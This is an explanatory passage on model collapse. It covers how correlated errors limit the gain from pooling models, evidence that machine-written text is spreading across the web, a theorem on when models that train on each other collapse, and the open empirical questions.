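Pooling helps most when the models' errors are independent. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and a share $c$ of it is common to all of them, the average of $M$ models has a variance of

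$$c + \frac{1-c}{M}$$

With four models and independent errors, the variance is 0.25. If half of the error is common, the variance is 0.63, and even a hundred models can't lower it below 0.5. The web shows signs of such common habits. According to Bestvater and colleagues, em dashes on pages that postdate ChatGPT rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026. Dolezal and colleagues found that machine-written websites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written ones, though both groups were very diverse.

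Models that learn from one another can also become more alike. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) describes earlier work by Vu and others in which regression models that all learned from each other performed better and behaved more similarly.

Wu and colleagues extend the analysis to any pattern of models training on data and on each other. They draw an arrow from each source to each model that trains on it. A source is stable if training never changes it, as with human text or a model with fixed weights. A model is unstable if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source. They prove that a model collapses if it is unstable or learns, directly or indirectly, from an unstable model. Collapse here means that the model's error becomes much larger than it would be with the same amount of real data.

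Suppose company A trains each new model on human travel problems, company B trains only on its own model's output, and company C trains on equal amounts of text from A's and B's models. B's squared error grows by one unit per round, as in simple replacement. Half of C's data comes from B, so C inherits half of B's error. After $t$ rounds, this adds $t/4$ units to C's squared error, so C also collapses, with error growing without limit, even though A is a good source. If B included some human text in every round, all three errors would stay bounded.

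The proof covers linear regression and, for very large samples, a wider group of statistical models. It assumes that each model trains only on the newest data and that all the models are meant to learn the same distribution. For the web, it implies that having many models does not by itself prevent instability, since a hundred models that learn only from each other are all unstable. The proof does not establish how large the error is when it stays bounded.

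People also choose and edit what they publish, which could work like a verifier between rounds. How well this works depends on what they select for. He and Govindan found that 80% of mostly machine-written sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 60% of other sites. One group of 18 sites sharing one advertising account had published over 290,000 posts, too many for careful checking. However, when Dolezal and colleagues had people check factual claims from new websites, the error rate did not rise measurably with the share of machine-written text.

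### What is known about large models

Dolezal and colleagues argue that a 35% share of new websites turns model collapse from a theoretical risk into a practical concern for pretraining. Visokay and colleagues expect later models to write less like people and more like earlier models. The best evidence for these concerns is how fast the machine-written share is growing. Turgeman and Tirer analyse bell curves and find that unlabelled synthetic data severely slows learning once less than half of each new batch is real. By Graphite's count, new articles are already near that point. English pages as a whole would reach it in early 2028 if their machine-written share kept rising by 10.8 percentage points a year, the rate Visokay and colleagues estimate since January 2025.

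The sceptics' best argument, which Schaeffer and colleagues make against the harshest experiments, is that developers keep older text and filter what they add. Many also add synthetic text on purpose and get better models. Scores on standard benchmarks have kept rising while machine-written text grew from almost nothing to perhaps a quarter of web pages. But benchmarks mostly test common skills, and the theory predicts that rare facts and styles disappear first. Rising scores are therefore good evidence against a general collapse, but they only weakly support the claim that nothing has been lost.

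Dolezal and colleagues call it an open question whether training on text from other companies' models harms a model as much as training on its own output. People alarmed by machine-written web text assume that it does. Dolezal and colleagues also expect such text to have little effect on fine-tuning, which mostly uses data that developers generate themselves.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because the companies with the leading closed models don't release their web data, the share of it that is machine-written after filtering, or the false positive rates of any detectors they use to filter it. A direct test would be to train two large models on equal amounts of identically filtered text, one from a 2021 web snapshot and one from a 2026 snapshot. Comparing them on rare facts from before 2021 would show whether models learn those facts less well from the newer web.
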